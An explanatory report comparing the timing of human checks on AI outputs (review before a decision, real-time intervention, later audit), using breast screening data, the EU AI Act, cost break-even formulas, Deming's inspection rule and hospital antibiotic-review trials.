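# When reviewing AI outputs before a decision catches more errors than auditing them afterwards

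## Three moments for a human check, and how breast screening tests them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Anyone who sets up this oversight has to choose when people check the system. A radiologist can check an AI system's reading of a scan before the patient hears the result. An operator can watch a machine while it works, ready to stop it. An auditor can review last month's cases. The choice affects how many errors people find, how much harm they can still prevent, and what the checking costs.

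Much of the best evidence on that choice comes from breast cancer screening, where two people routinely judge the same image and many of the cancers they miss are eventually found.

### One output on a timeline

When an AI system judges that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, shows no sign of cancer, a person may review the judgement before the clinic acts on it by sending the woman an all-clear. The consequences come to light months or years later.

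*Pre-decision review* happens after the system produces an output and before anyone acts on it. No person or other system has relied on the output yet, so correcting it takes some of the reviewer's time and delays the action. *Real-time intervention* happens during the action, and it requires a system that acts over a stretch of time, such as a car or a program running commands on a computer. A person watches the system act and can stop or correct it. *After-the-fact audit* happens once the output has taken effect, and it may cover every case or only a sample.

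In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose classifying a human check by whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, which is a better test than timing alone. A clinic that holds a day's results and releases them after an evening check is doing pre-decision review, even though hours have passed. Someone who reads a log five minutes after an AI system has sent an email is doing an audit.

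Baum and Laux also separate approval from veto. An older scale of automation treats them as adjacent levels. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, and at the next, it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. If the human is distracted, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one subject to veto acts anyway. Approval is the simplest form of pre-decision review. A veto window is closer to real-time intervention because it protects only while somebody is paying attention. One person can have several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to react.

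Audits have a different limit, in that their corrections can help only later cases. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they reviewed anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, with a quota of at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor spotted a bad explanation, the student had already read it. The tutors' feedback was used to improve the assistant's answers only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before it affected students. The tutors stayed unsure whether their work mattered. The study did not try to count the errors they caught, and eight tutors on one course are too few to show how many errors such reviews catch.

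Authors use these terms differently, so it helps to look at what the person did. Gaube and colleagues, for example, call it "real-time oversight" when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient. If nobody has acted on the report yet, that counts here as pre-decision review.

### How a screening programme works

England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 up to 71 for a mammogram every three years. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

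In double reading, two readers, who may be radiologists or specially qualified radiographers, judge each woman's images. Each decides whether to *recall* her, or call her back for further tests. If both see nothing wrong, she gets the all-clear. If they disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, where a further reader or a panel makes the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases where both readers want a recall. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied one London centre of each type. With two human readers, the centre that arbitrated only disagreements sent 3.9% of women to arbitration, and the other sent 11.3%.

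The NHS guidance *Breast screening* lets services pair any two readers, though preferably an inexperienced reader with an experienced one. It requires a single arbitrator to be a third reader at consultant level with a suitable record of accuracy.

Arbitration mainly spares healthy women an unnecessary recall. If the centres in the London study had recalled every woman either human reader flagged, they would have correctly cleared 91.3% of the women without cancer. With arbitration, they correctly cleared 96.5%, but arbitration also dismissed some real cancers.

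An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due, typically because the woman has noticed symptoms. Warren and colleagues counted 136 among the 45,602 women in their analysis, about 3 per 1,000. Some of these tumours were probably invisible on the earlier mammogram or had not yet developed, so an interval cancer is only a possible reading error until someone re-examines the image.

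Screening therefore covers two of the three timings. The second reading and the arbitration are pre-decision review, since both happen before the woman gets a result. Re-examining the images of interval cancers is an audit. Screening has no counterpart to real-time intervention, because reading a mammogram involves no ongoing action by the system that a person could interrupt. Evidence on real-time intervention has to come from systems that act, above all AI agents, which carry out tasks such as running commands.

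### Counting what a check catches

The table follows 1,000 women through double reading by two people. It uses the rates Warren and colleagues report for their human-only pathway, with counts rounded to whole numbers.

| | Cancer | No cancer before the next screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 8 | 34 | 42 |
| Not recalled | 3 | 955 | 958 |
| Total | 11 | 989 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that the readers recall, here 8 of 11, or 73%. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall, here 955 of 989, or just under 97%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 8 of 42. This is 19% in the table and 18.0% in the unrounded data, so roughly four out of five recalls are false alarms. The *cancer detection rate* is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, which is 8 in the table and 7.6 before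 rounding.

No single measure is enough. A reader who recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity but no specificity. Overall accuracy is close to useless when errors are rare, because a reader who cleared every woman would be right about 989 in 1,000 and still find no cancer. The same measures work for any check of AI output, with "wrong output" in place of cancer and "flagged by the reviewer" in place of recall.

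Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a missed case. Warren and colleagues give 48.0% for the same human pathway, far below the table's 73%, but the readers did no worse. The figure is lower because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and included the 235 cancers found at the next screening round, three years later. This adds about five cancers per 1,000 women to those the readers could have found. Comparing a 73% from one study with a 48% from another would be a mistake unless both used the same definition. Detection rates need similar care. The national figure of 9.0 per 1,000 covers a different year and a wider age range than the 7.6 from two London centres, so the difference is weak evidence of who reads better.

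### Why screening is a good test

Large samples matter because the errors are rare. In a study of 1,000 women with 11 cancers, detecting one more cancer changes sensitivity by nine percentage points. The London study included 723 cancers, and its 48.0% figure still has a margin of error of almost four points either way. The readers are also well practised, because the NHS's *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* requires each of them to do at least 5,000 readings a year.

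A cancer missed at screening also usually surfaces later, through symptoms or at the next round. When a chatbot gives a student a wrong explanation, quite possibly nobody ever finds out, so a reviewer's misses stay uncounted. Reading mammograms is also a short task that people repeat thousands of times in the same form, so a programme can count the readings and time them. Some studies don't time them. Warren and colleagues, for example, counted readings and arbitrations, then estimated reading time by assuming that one arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

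Cancer detection is an imperfect measure. NHS England acknowledges that screening picks up some slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate is not entirely a benefit. Studies that reuse old records also favour the original readers. A cancer counts as "screen-detected" because human readers found it at the time, so the human pathway in the London study automatically scores 100% on those cancers before arbitration. A tumour that only the software noticed is counted if it is diagnosed later, and otherwise looks like a false alarm.

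### Who is checking whom

Research on "AI and double reading" mixes three arrangements.

In ordinary double reading, one trained person checks another's reading without AI, so the results show what the second human reader adds.

In other studies, AI software reads the same images as a radiologist, and a disagreement triggers another look. This can be a very good way to find cancer, but it is a check on the radiologist rather than on the AI.

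Oversight of AI in the strict sense occurs only when a human checks the AI's output and has the power to reject it. This follows from the definition by Gaube and colleagues, which requires people to monitor the AI system itself.

A single study can include more than one of these. Warren and colleagues replaced the second human reader with an AI tool made by Google, which is AI checking a human. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated and could overrule the tool's recalls, which is a human checking AI. The pathway with AI did no worse than two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points, on both sensitivity and specificity. That result covers the whole pathway, so to learn how well people catch the tool's mistakes, one has to look at the arbitration step separately.

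Evidence on humans checking humans has some relevance to AI because it indicates how much a second look can add and how much labour it takes. But software may fail on different images from a tired colleague, and a reviewer who sees the software's answer first may drift towards it (anchoring) or accept it against their own evidence (automation bias). Figures from double reading are best treated as a guide to what careful review might achieve, and should be reported with who checked whom.

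### What the law asks for

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

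That list allows for checks at different times. Overriding an output suits review before a decision, a stop button suits real-time intervention, and "reverse" allows correction afterwards. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule is much like double reading. Lawmakers can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

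As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Medical devices, including software that reads mammograms, are in the second group. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, records two missed deadlines and only one finished standard. The Act does not govern the NHS's screening in England, which is outside the EU.

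It is debatable whether a compulsory signature satisfies Article 14. Baum and Laux think a signature alone does not, because if the process cannot produce a decision without it, the signer is part of that process and may sign out of routine. In their view, oversight in the legal sense needs someone who is willing and able to correct the process. Gaube and colleagues are less strict and count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as an overseer. The two views overlap, since Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both part of the process and its overseer, and both views require a reviewer who is truly able to refuse.

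A 2026 commentary in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* breaks that capacity into four conditions. As Duke Health's *Comment* summarises it, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that oversight is meaningful when the clinician knows the system, has enough time to judge its output, has the authority to dispute its advice, and can step in in practice, not merely when a clinician is present. The conditions come from argument, and the summary reports no experiment on how many errors get through when one is missing, but they are still useful for assessing a proposed check. The tutors on the statistics course could take their time over a conversation but could not change what the student had already read. Someone watching a fast system may have full authority and a working stop button but too few seconds to judge the output. A pre-decision reviewer can meet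 all four conditions if the employer allows enough time per case and supports a reviewer who disputes the AI's advice.

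## Working out which moment is worth paying for

The choice between pre-decision review and an after-the-fact audit depends on a simple calculation with five inputs. Most organisations will have to guess one or two of them.

The error rate, *p*, is the share of outputs that are wrong. *H* is the harm, in money, that one error does if nobody ever corrects it. The sensitivity of pre-decision review, *d1*, is the share of errors it catches, and *d2* is the same share for an audit. The *recoverable share*, *r*, is the fraction of an error's harm that people can still prevent or undo when an audit finds it.

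The recoverable share varies widely. A firm that pays an invoice twice can usually get nearly all the money back, so *r* is close to 1. For the statistics students whose tutors saw a bad explanation only afterwards, *r* was close to 0. The share also depends on how soon the audit happens. An audit the next morning may catch a wrong prescription after the patient has taken one tablet, while a quarterly audit may not catch it until they have taken ninety.

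### The break-even formula

Review prevents the whole harm of each error it catches, so on average it saves *p* × *H* × *d1* per output. An audit of every output saves *p* × *H* × *d2* × *r*. The difference is

*p* × *H* × (*d1* − *r* × *d2*)

and review is the better buy when this comes to more than its extra cost in labour, delay and false alarms.

Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong and each error does $1,000 of harm. Review catches 60% of the errors and an audit catches 80%, perhaps because the auditor has more time. Review then saves $6.00 per output. If 30% of the harm is recoverable, the audit saves $2.40, which is $3.60 less than review. If 90% is recoverable, the audit saves $7.20, which is $1.20 more than review. If both cost the same, they break even when the recoverable share of harm, *r*, equals review's detection rate, *d1*, divided by the audit's, *d2*, which here is 0.75.

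The table changes one input at a time, starting from the example with *r* at 0.3.

| Change | Review saves per output | Audit saves per output | Review's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $2.40 | $3.60 |
| *r* rises to 0.9 | $6.00 | $7.20 | −$1.20 |
| *p* falls to 0.1% | $0.60 | $0.24 | $0.36 |
| *H* rises to $10,000 | $60.00 | $24.00 | $36.00 |
| *d1* falls to 0.3 | $3.00 | $2.40 | $0.60 |
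| *d2* rises to 0.95 | $6.00 | $2.85 | $3.15 |

The error rate and the harm determine how large the advantage of one check over the other is, and so whether it covers the cost, but they never change which check saves more. With errors ten times rarer, review's advantage is 36 cents, or about half a minute of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour. Better detection in an audit is also poor value when little is recoverable. At *r* = 0.3, ten extra percentage points of *d2* add 30 cents, while ten extra points of *d1* add a dollar.

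The same calculation works for real-time intervention if *r* instead stands for the share of the harm that the operator can still prevent when stepping in.

### Adding the costs

The cost of reviewing outputs before a decision includes false alarms, which are easy to forget. If a reviewer wrongly holds up 3% of sound outputs and each false alarm costs $20 to sort out, that adds about 60 cents per output. The two human readers in London recalled women without cancer at roughly that 3% rate. Audits also produce false alarms, but those don't delay decisions.

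If review costs $2 more per output than an audit in total, the break-even recoverable share drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Review must also save more than it costs, so in the example it must cost less than $6 per output. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that whether review meets this second condition depends on the kind of work. Pulling fields out of a document is slow but checking them is quick, so an AI tool pays for itself even if someone reviews every output. But when checking a judgement takes nearly as long as making it, reviewing every output cancels the saving from using AI.

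A caught error still costs something to fix. The cost model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) therefore adds the cost of redoing the task whenever a worker detects an AI error. The simpler formula can account for this by subtracting the cost of an early fix from *H*.

People often can't agree on how much an error costs, so it helps to calculate the break-even cost instead. If review costs $2 extra and *r* is 0.3, review is the better choice when an error does more than about $556 of harm, and people may find it easier to agree on whether the harm exceeds that amount. Lijo (2026) does the same calculation with time in *Counting the Bandages*. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

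### Doing both, or auditing a sample

An organisation can also review first and audit afterwards. If the audit catches 80% of the errors the review missed, the two together save $6.00 plus $3.20 × *r* per output. At *r* = 0.3, adding the audit to the review saves only another 96 cents. At *r* = 0.9, where the audit alone saves more than the review alone, adding the review to the audit still saves another $1.68. Both figures are probably too high, since an error the reviewer misses is more likely than most to be missed by the auditor.

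Most audits cover only a sample. Auditing one output in ten saves and costs a tenth as much as auditing them all. At *r* = 0.9 it saves 72 cents per output, which is less than full review saves. Before costs, an audit would have to cover 83% of outputs to match full review. A small audit can still be better value when review costs nearly as much as it saves.

Sampling makes little sense as a way to correct errors, though, because if auditing one output saves more than it costs, so does auditing the next, and if it doesn't, even a small sample is a loss. Sampling is more useful for learning something, such as the error rate, although rarer errors require larger samples. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a similar result for checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

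### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced the same problem decades ago. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1989) asks whether a manufacturer should inspect parts from a supplier or send them straight to the production line. The manufacturer should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above *k1*/*k2*, and none if it is below, where *k1* is the cost of inspecting one part and *k2* is the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product that fails because of a bad part.

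The proof compares the average cost per part with and without inspection. Inspecting costs *k1* for every part, while not inspecting costs *k2* for each defective part, or *p* × *k2* per part on average. The factory has to replace the bad part either way, so that cost cancels out. In terms of the formula above, *k2* is the harm that waiting adds, *H* × (1 − *r*), and the proof assumes that both checks catch everything.

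One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents, and replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost 100 times as much. Testing every circuit would have saved money if more than 1% were defective, but only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit. With 60 circuits in a set, the waste came to $17.76 per set, nearly a tenth of the manufacturing cost.

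A card exercise in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) shows that the defect rate alone doesn't determine whether inspection saves money. Players deal 15 cards and treat clubs as defective, so a quarter of the parts are bad. If inspection costs $1 and a late repair $10, inspecting everything costs about $20 on average and inspecting nothing about $42. If inspection costs $2 and a late repair $5, inspecting nothing is cheaper, averaging about $29 compared with $40 for inspecting everything.

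Deming's rule deals with one part at a time. It assumes that a defective part always makes the finished product fail its test and a good part never does, that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, and that the supplier provides spare parts to replace bad ones. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* reaches a similar result for a production line with several inspection points. Under certain conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect either the whole batch or nothing at each point.

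The final test matters most for anyone applying the rule elsewhere, because it catches every defect before the product leaves the factory, at a cost the factory can look up. An AI system's output often gets no such test, so a mistake goes straight to a customer or patient. Deming (1971) argued in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* that nobody can calculate the cost of a defective item once it is on the market. The later book explains that the repair bill is only a small part of that cost, because the unhappy customer stops buying and tells other people.

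### Imperfect inspectors

Human checkers miss some errors, so the error rate has to be higher before checking is worthwhile. If a checker catches a share *d1* of the errors, the threshold becomes *k1* / (*d1* × *k2*).

This matters in another of Deming's examples, from William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents, and correcting an error later cost $500 on average, so the threshold for checking was one error in 2,000 transactions. The section's work contained at least one in 1,000, so Deming recommended checking everything. But he also says that a checker in this kind of work may find only half the errors, or two thirds at best. If checkers find half, the threshold doubles to one in 1,000, and full checking only just breaks even at the section's minimum error rate. Deming preferred to have two people do the calculation separately, without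 seeing each other's methods or results, and let a machine compare the answers.

The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on how long they spend checking. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it, and 600 minutes to deal with if nobody does. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best checking time is a little over four minutes per draft at an error rate of 2%, which catches 58% of the errors, and twelve minutes at 10%, which catches 92%.

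In both cases about 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong, because the reviewer of the more accurate system rationally spends less time on each draft. Improving the AI system's accuracy therefore saves review time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out wrong until the system's error rate falls below the threshold, when checking stops altogether. This result depends on the assumed shape of the search, and Lijo finds that it holds only roughly, or not at all, under other assumptions. It is still a reason not to use one system's *d1* in the calculation for another.

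An organisation can also change the conditions that produce these numbers. In Deming's 1971 paper, a calculation showed that the cheapest way to reach a required reliability was to give each inspector 60 items a day. That would have taken more inspectors than the company could find or house, so the statistician improved supervision and physical working conditions instead. After a trial period, the best workload had tripled.

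### Unstable error rates

The rule also requires what Deming calls "statistical control", meaning that defects vary only at random around a steady average. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, describes this as an achievement rather than the natural state of a manufacturing process. A manufacturer reaches it by removing causes of trouble one at a time, and until then cannot rationally predict its costs.

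An AI system's error rate can stop being steady overnight, for instance when the supplier updates the model or new users ask different questions. If the rate could then be above or below the threshold, the all-or-none rule is not a safe guide. In that case, Deming would inspect everything or use the rules from Joyce Orsini's 1982 doctoral dissertation. Under her rules, a factory inspects every part if a late repair costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and none if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, it tests 200 parts from each batch, accepts the rest if all 200 are good, and inspects the whole batch if even one is bad.

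Such a sample is useful only because the process is unstable. When defects are independent and their rate is steady, you can't infer anything about the rest of a batch from two bad parts in a sample. Even then, Deming wanted factories to keep inspecting some incoming parts, because they could only know the rate was steady by continuing to measure it.

In several of the manufacturing cases that Papadakis examined in 1985, the process did not improve enough over a long period, so full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. The rule did well in those cases, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it.

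When the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to guess high. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per draft on average, counting the time that missed errors cost later. One who believes that they are ten times more common loses about seven. (The first figure assumes a true error rate above 8.5%.)

### Regulation before harm, liability after it

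Economists have studied a similar choice for society. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, compares safety rules that apply before an accident with lawsuits that follow one. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

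Liability works better than regulation when firms understand their own risks and the regulator doesn't. A regulator who can't tell firms apart has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Under liability, each firm can match its precautions to its own risk.

Regulation does better than liability when firms expect to escape paying for the harm they cause. In Shavell's (1983) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm facing liability chooses its precautions as if the harm were the smaller of the actual harm and the firm's assets, multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. A firm with $1 million in assets that could do $5 million of damage and has a 50% chance of being sued will therefore take only as much care as a $500,000 harm would justify. Health and environmental damage often fits this pattern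 because it can be hard to trace or spread thinly over many people.

Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that a regulator ordinarily has to check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed, while a court looks only at cases where someone has. Pre-decision review has the same drawback as regulation, since most of the outputs it covers are sound.

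In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if firms would always pay in full for the harm they cause, liability is enough by itself, and if they would hardly ever pay, adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

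When a firm has few assets or is unlikely to be sued, little can be recovered after the event, much as when the recoverable share in the formula is low. But the parallel is loose, because liability works mainly by making firms careful in advance, while an audit makes an AI system less error-prone only if somebody uses the findings to change it.

By Shavell's argument, the choice can also depend on whose harm is counted in *H*. Suppose a company expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage its errors do. It will count $200 per error instead of $1,000, and at *r* = 0.3 review's advantage shrinks from $3.60 to $0.72. If review costs $2 more than an audit, the company will choose the audit, even though review would be better when everyone's harm is counted.

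Two theoretical papers disagree somewhat about how firms handle verification. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation is getting cheaper much faster than human checking, which pushes firms to use AI output that nobody has verified. In the model from *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners do not necessarily buy too little verification for the AI capacity they have, but society would still gain if they moved a little of their spending from capacity to verification.

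### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each output separately and the two checks as independent. Evidence that arrives only later, such as a patient's return to hospital, therefore counts in an audit's favour only as far as it raises *d2*. The formula also leaves out faults that repeat until somebody finds them, where one discovery can prevent many later errors.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a reviewer who knows an audit will follow is less careful, which would weaken the case for doing both. In the example with *r* at 0.3, review alone saves $6.00 per output, and adding a full audit raises this to $6.96. If the reviewer then catches 50% of errors instead of 60%, review and audit together save only $6.20. If the reviewer catches less than about 47%, the two checks save less than the original review did alone, even if the audit is free.

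It is uncertain how much reviewers relax when they expect a later audit. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Lijo in which an AI model, not a person, checked drafts against company filings. Each draft contained nine figures. When Lijo told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment tested the effect of a false error rate, not of a coming audit, and Lijo cautions that it has no direct bearing on people. An audit could also make reviewers more careful if they have to answer for what it finds, much as the threat of a lawsuit does for Shavell's firms.

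## What hospitals found when they tried both timings

In the break-even formula, later evidence helps an audit only by raising its detection rate. In a hospital, that evidence can be the main reason to wait. A laboratory usually needs a day or more to grow and identify the bacteria in a patient's blood or urine, so a pharmacist who checks an antibiotic order on the third day often has results that weren't available on the first.

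Hospitals have tried both timings on antibiotic orders, and in many hospitals a senior doctor checks the night's emergency radiology work the next morning. In all the studies of these practices, clinicians checked other clinicians' work, and no AI was involved.

### Antibiotic orders in four community hospitals

Between 30% and 50% of antibiotic use is inappropriate, according to *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019). Overuse breeds resistant bacteria, so many hospitals check antibiotic orders. One method is prior approval, a pre-decision review in which a pharmacist or infection specialist must agree before the patient gets the drug. Another is to look at the prescription two or three days into treatment and advise the doctor to continue, change or stop it. This later check audits the doses already given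 and reviews the ones still to come.

Anderson and colleagues tried to compare the two methods in four community hospitals in North Carolina, but the hospitals refused prior approval. Their leaders believed that doctors did not want restrictions on prescribing, and were unwilling to impose them without infection specialists available at all times. The researchers settled for a weaker version, in which the patient got the first dose immediately and a pharmacist then had to approve the prescription. The trial therefore compared an early check with a later one, both after treatment had begun.

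Two hospitals spent six months on early review, paused for a month, and then spent six months on review at about 72 hours. The other two did the same in the opposite order. The pharmacists reviewed vancomycin, piperacillin-tazobactam and a group of drugs called carbapenems, and had on average less than three hours' training for the task.

| | Early review | Review at about 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
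| Admissions reviewed | 1,456 | 1,236 |
| Culture results available | 27.7% | 52.8% |
| Prescription judged inappropriate | 20.4% | 41.0% |
| Pharmacist advised a narrower drug or none | 13.0% | 29.1% |
| Pharmacist advised a different dose | 15.9% | 9.6% |
| Doctor followed the advice in full, where given | 64.1% | 53.5% |

At the later check, pharmacists found twice the rate of inappropriate prescriptions, but not necessarily twice as many of the original errors. A drug that kills many kinds of bacteria can be the right choice on Monday but inappropriate by Thursday, once the laboratory has identified which kind the patient has. At 72 hours the pharmacists were partly finding prescriptions that had been wrong from the start and partly finding ones that no longer suited the patient given the new results. Their advice fits this explanation. Early on they mostly corrected doses, which doesn't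 require a culture result, and later they mostly told doctors to narrow the treatment or stop it.

The pharmacists decided what was inappropriate and nobody reviewed their judgements, so the trial did not measure the sensitivity of either timing. They also relied on the medical record alone in 57.9% of cases in early review, compared with 32.3% in later review, when they phoned the doctor far more often. The extra calls could be a result of finding more to discuss, or part of the reason they found more.

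Doctors were less willing to act on the later advice. Anderson and colleagues don't explain why, but a doctor whose patient is recovering on the current drug may see little reason to change it. Counting only the advice that doctors followed in full, the two timings changed nearly the same number of prescriptions per 100 admissions reviewed, about 19.5 for early review and about 20.1 for later review.

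Total antibiotic use was similar under both timings, at 925 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days during later review and 931 during early review. Compared with the same months a year before, use fell by about 4% during later review and did not fall during early review. The fall appears because the later-review periods started from a higher level, 965 compared with 927, so it is only limited support for waiting.

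Of the 80 doctors who answered the question, 25 (31%) said they had at least once picked a different antibiotic to avoid the pharmacist's check. This was if anything more common during later review (14 of 37 doctors) than when the check held up treatment (11 of 43), though the numbers are too small to rank the two. Far more cases escaped review because the pharmacists had other duties and reached only 2,692 of 8,593 eligible patients. At that coverage, even a reviewer who never missed anything would catch less than a third of the errors.

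### Two university hospitals with opposite results

A trial by Pranita Tamma of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues did include real prior approval. Two of the four medical teams started under each method, and all four switched after four months. At least two infectious disease clinicians judged whether each patient's treatment was appropriate.

Healio's *Post-prescription review associated with fewer days of antibiotic therapy* (2016) reports that on day 1, 34% of patients under prior approval were on treatment that broke the guidelines, compared with 41% of patients under later review, whose prescriptions the reviewers had not yet seen. By day 3, the figures were 57% under prior approval and 36% under later review. Prior approval improved the first choice a little, but many of the approved prescriptions then went out of date, and nobody was assigned to check them again. Patients under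 later review also spent less time on antibiotics, with a median of 6 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 8 under prior approval.

The two arms differed in staffing as well as timing. Buckel (2017), in *The State of Stewardship Research*, describes approvals by a clinical pharmacist or a trainee specialist, while two members of the antibiotic team did the later reviews and met the doctors in person at the same time every weekday. Some of the later reviews' advantage may come from the extra person and the conversation. Although the later reviews led to shorter treatment, the two methods did equally well on deaths in hospital, length of stay and infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics.

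The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania got the opposite result. In June 2009 it dropped prior approval for three drugs and began auditing their use instead. Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014) compared the two years before the change with the two years after, covering 55,336 patients, in *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*. Total use of these and similar drugs had been falling by 9.75 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days every month. After the change, the monthly trend was 9.65 higher, so the decline nearly stopped. For the broad-spectrum drugs at the centre of the change, a fall of 4.00 a month became a rise of 0.80. Hospital stays, which had been getting shorter, got longer.

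Jenkins (2015), in *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback*, points out that antifungal use also rose after 2009, even though antifungals needed prior approval throughout. This makes it harder to blame the audit, since something else at the hospital may have changed. But use of other broad-spectrum antibiotics that still needed approval did not change significantly, which is what one would expect if dropping approval was the cause. The Johns Hopkins trial has the better design because each team worked under both methods, but it was much smaller, with about 1,500 patients on antibiotics.

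The two results are easier to reconcile given that prior approval stops unneeded courses from starting, while later review shortens courses already under way. Suppose a doctor orders seven days of a drug the patient doesn't need. Refusing it at the start avoids seven days of treatment and stopping it after three days avoids four, so later review must stop 1.75 times as many such courses to avoid the same amount. If the course were only three days long, a check at 72 hours would avoid none of it. In North Carolina, pharmacists advised narrowing or stopping treatment 2.2 times as often at 72 hours as in early review. Doctors followed the later advice less often, which lowers the ratio to about 1.9. That slightly favours waiting, provided doctors ignored every kind of advice equally often.

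Prior approval also works only while someone is there to give it. *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (LaRosa, Fishman and Lautenbach, 2007) investigated "stealth dosing", in which doctors hold back an order until the approvers have gone home. Such orders are more likely to be unnecessary or to conflict with guidelines, according to a US health agency's summary, *Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials*.

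Tamma and colleagues would do both checks, or only the later one if a hospital can't afford both. Jenkins also thinks combining them makes sense. Anderson and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a trial at 15 community hospitals, where antibiotic use fell most in the hospitals that had both later review and strict prior approval overseen by specialists. Children's hospitals in the United States have mostly moved away from relying on approval alone. In the survey *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, 3 programmes named prior approval as their main method, 32 named later audit and 25 a mixture.

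### Scans that a trainee reads overnight

At many teaching hospitals, a radiologist in training reports emergency scans at night, and other doctors treat patients or send them home based on that report. The next day, a senior radiologist with more experience checks it using the same images. This check is an audit, and the patients who are called back afterwards give some idea of how much harm a delay of several hours does.

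Son, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies*, studied eight years of cases in which a large hospital in Seoul called emergency patients back because a senior radiologist disagreed with a trainee's reading of a CT or MRI scan. The hospital called back 759 of 171,419 emergency patients (0.4%), and the researchers could follow 686 of them. Of these, 147 (21.4%) needed inpatient care and 41 (6.0%) had an adverse outcome, which was a delayed operation in 40 cases and a stay in intensive care in one. No patient died in hospital within 30 days. That is roughly one known adverse outcome per 4,000 emergency patients, but this leaves out anyone who was still in the hospital when the senior radiologist found the error.

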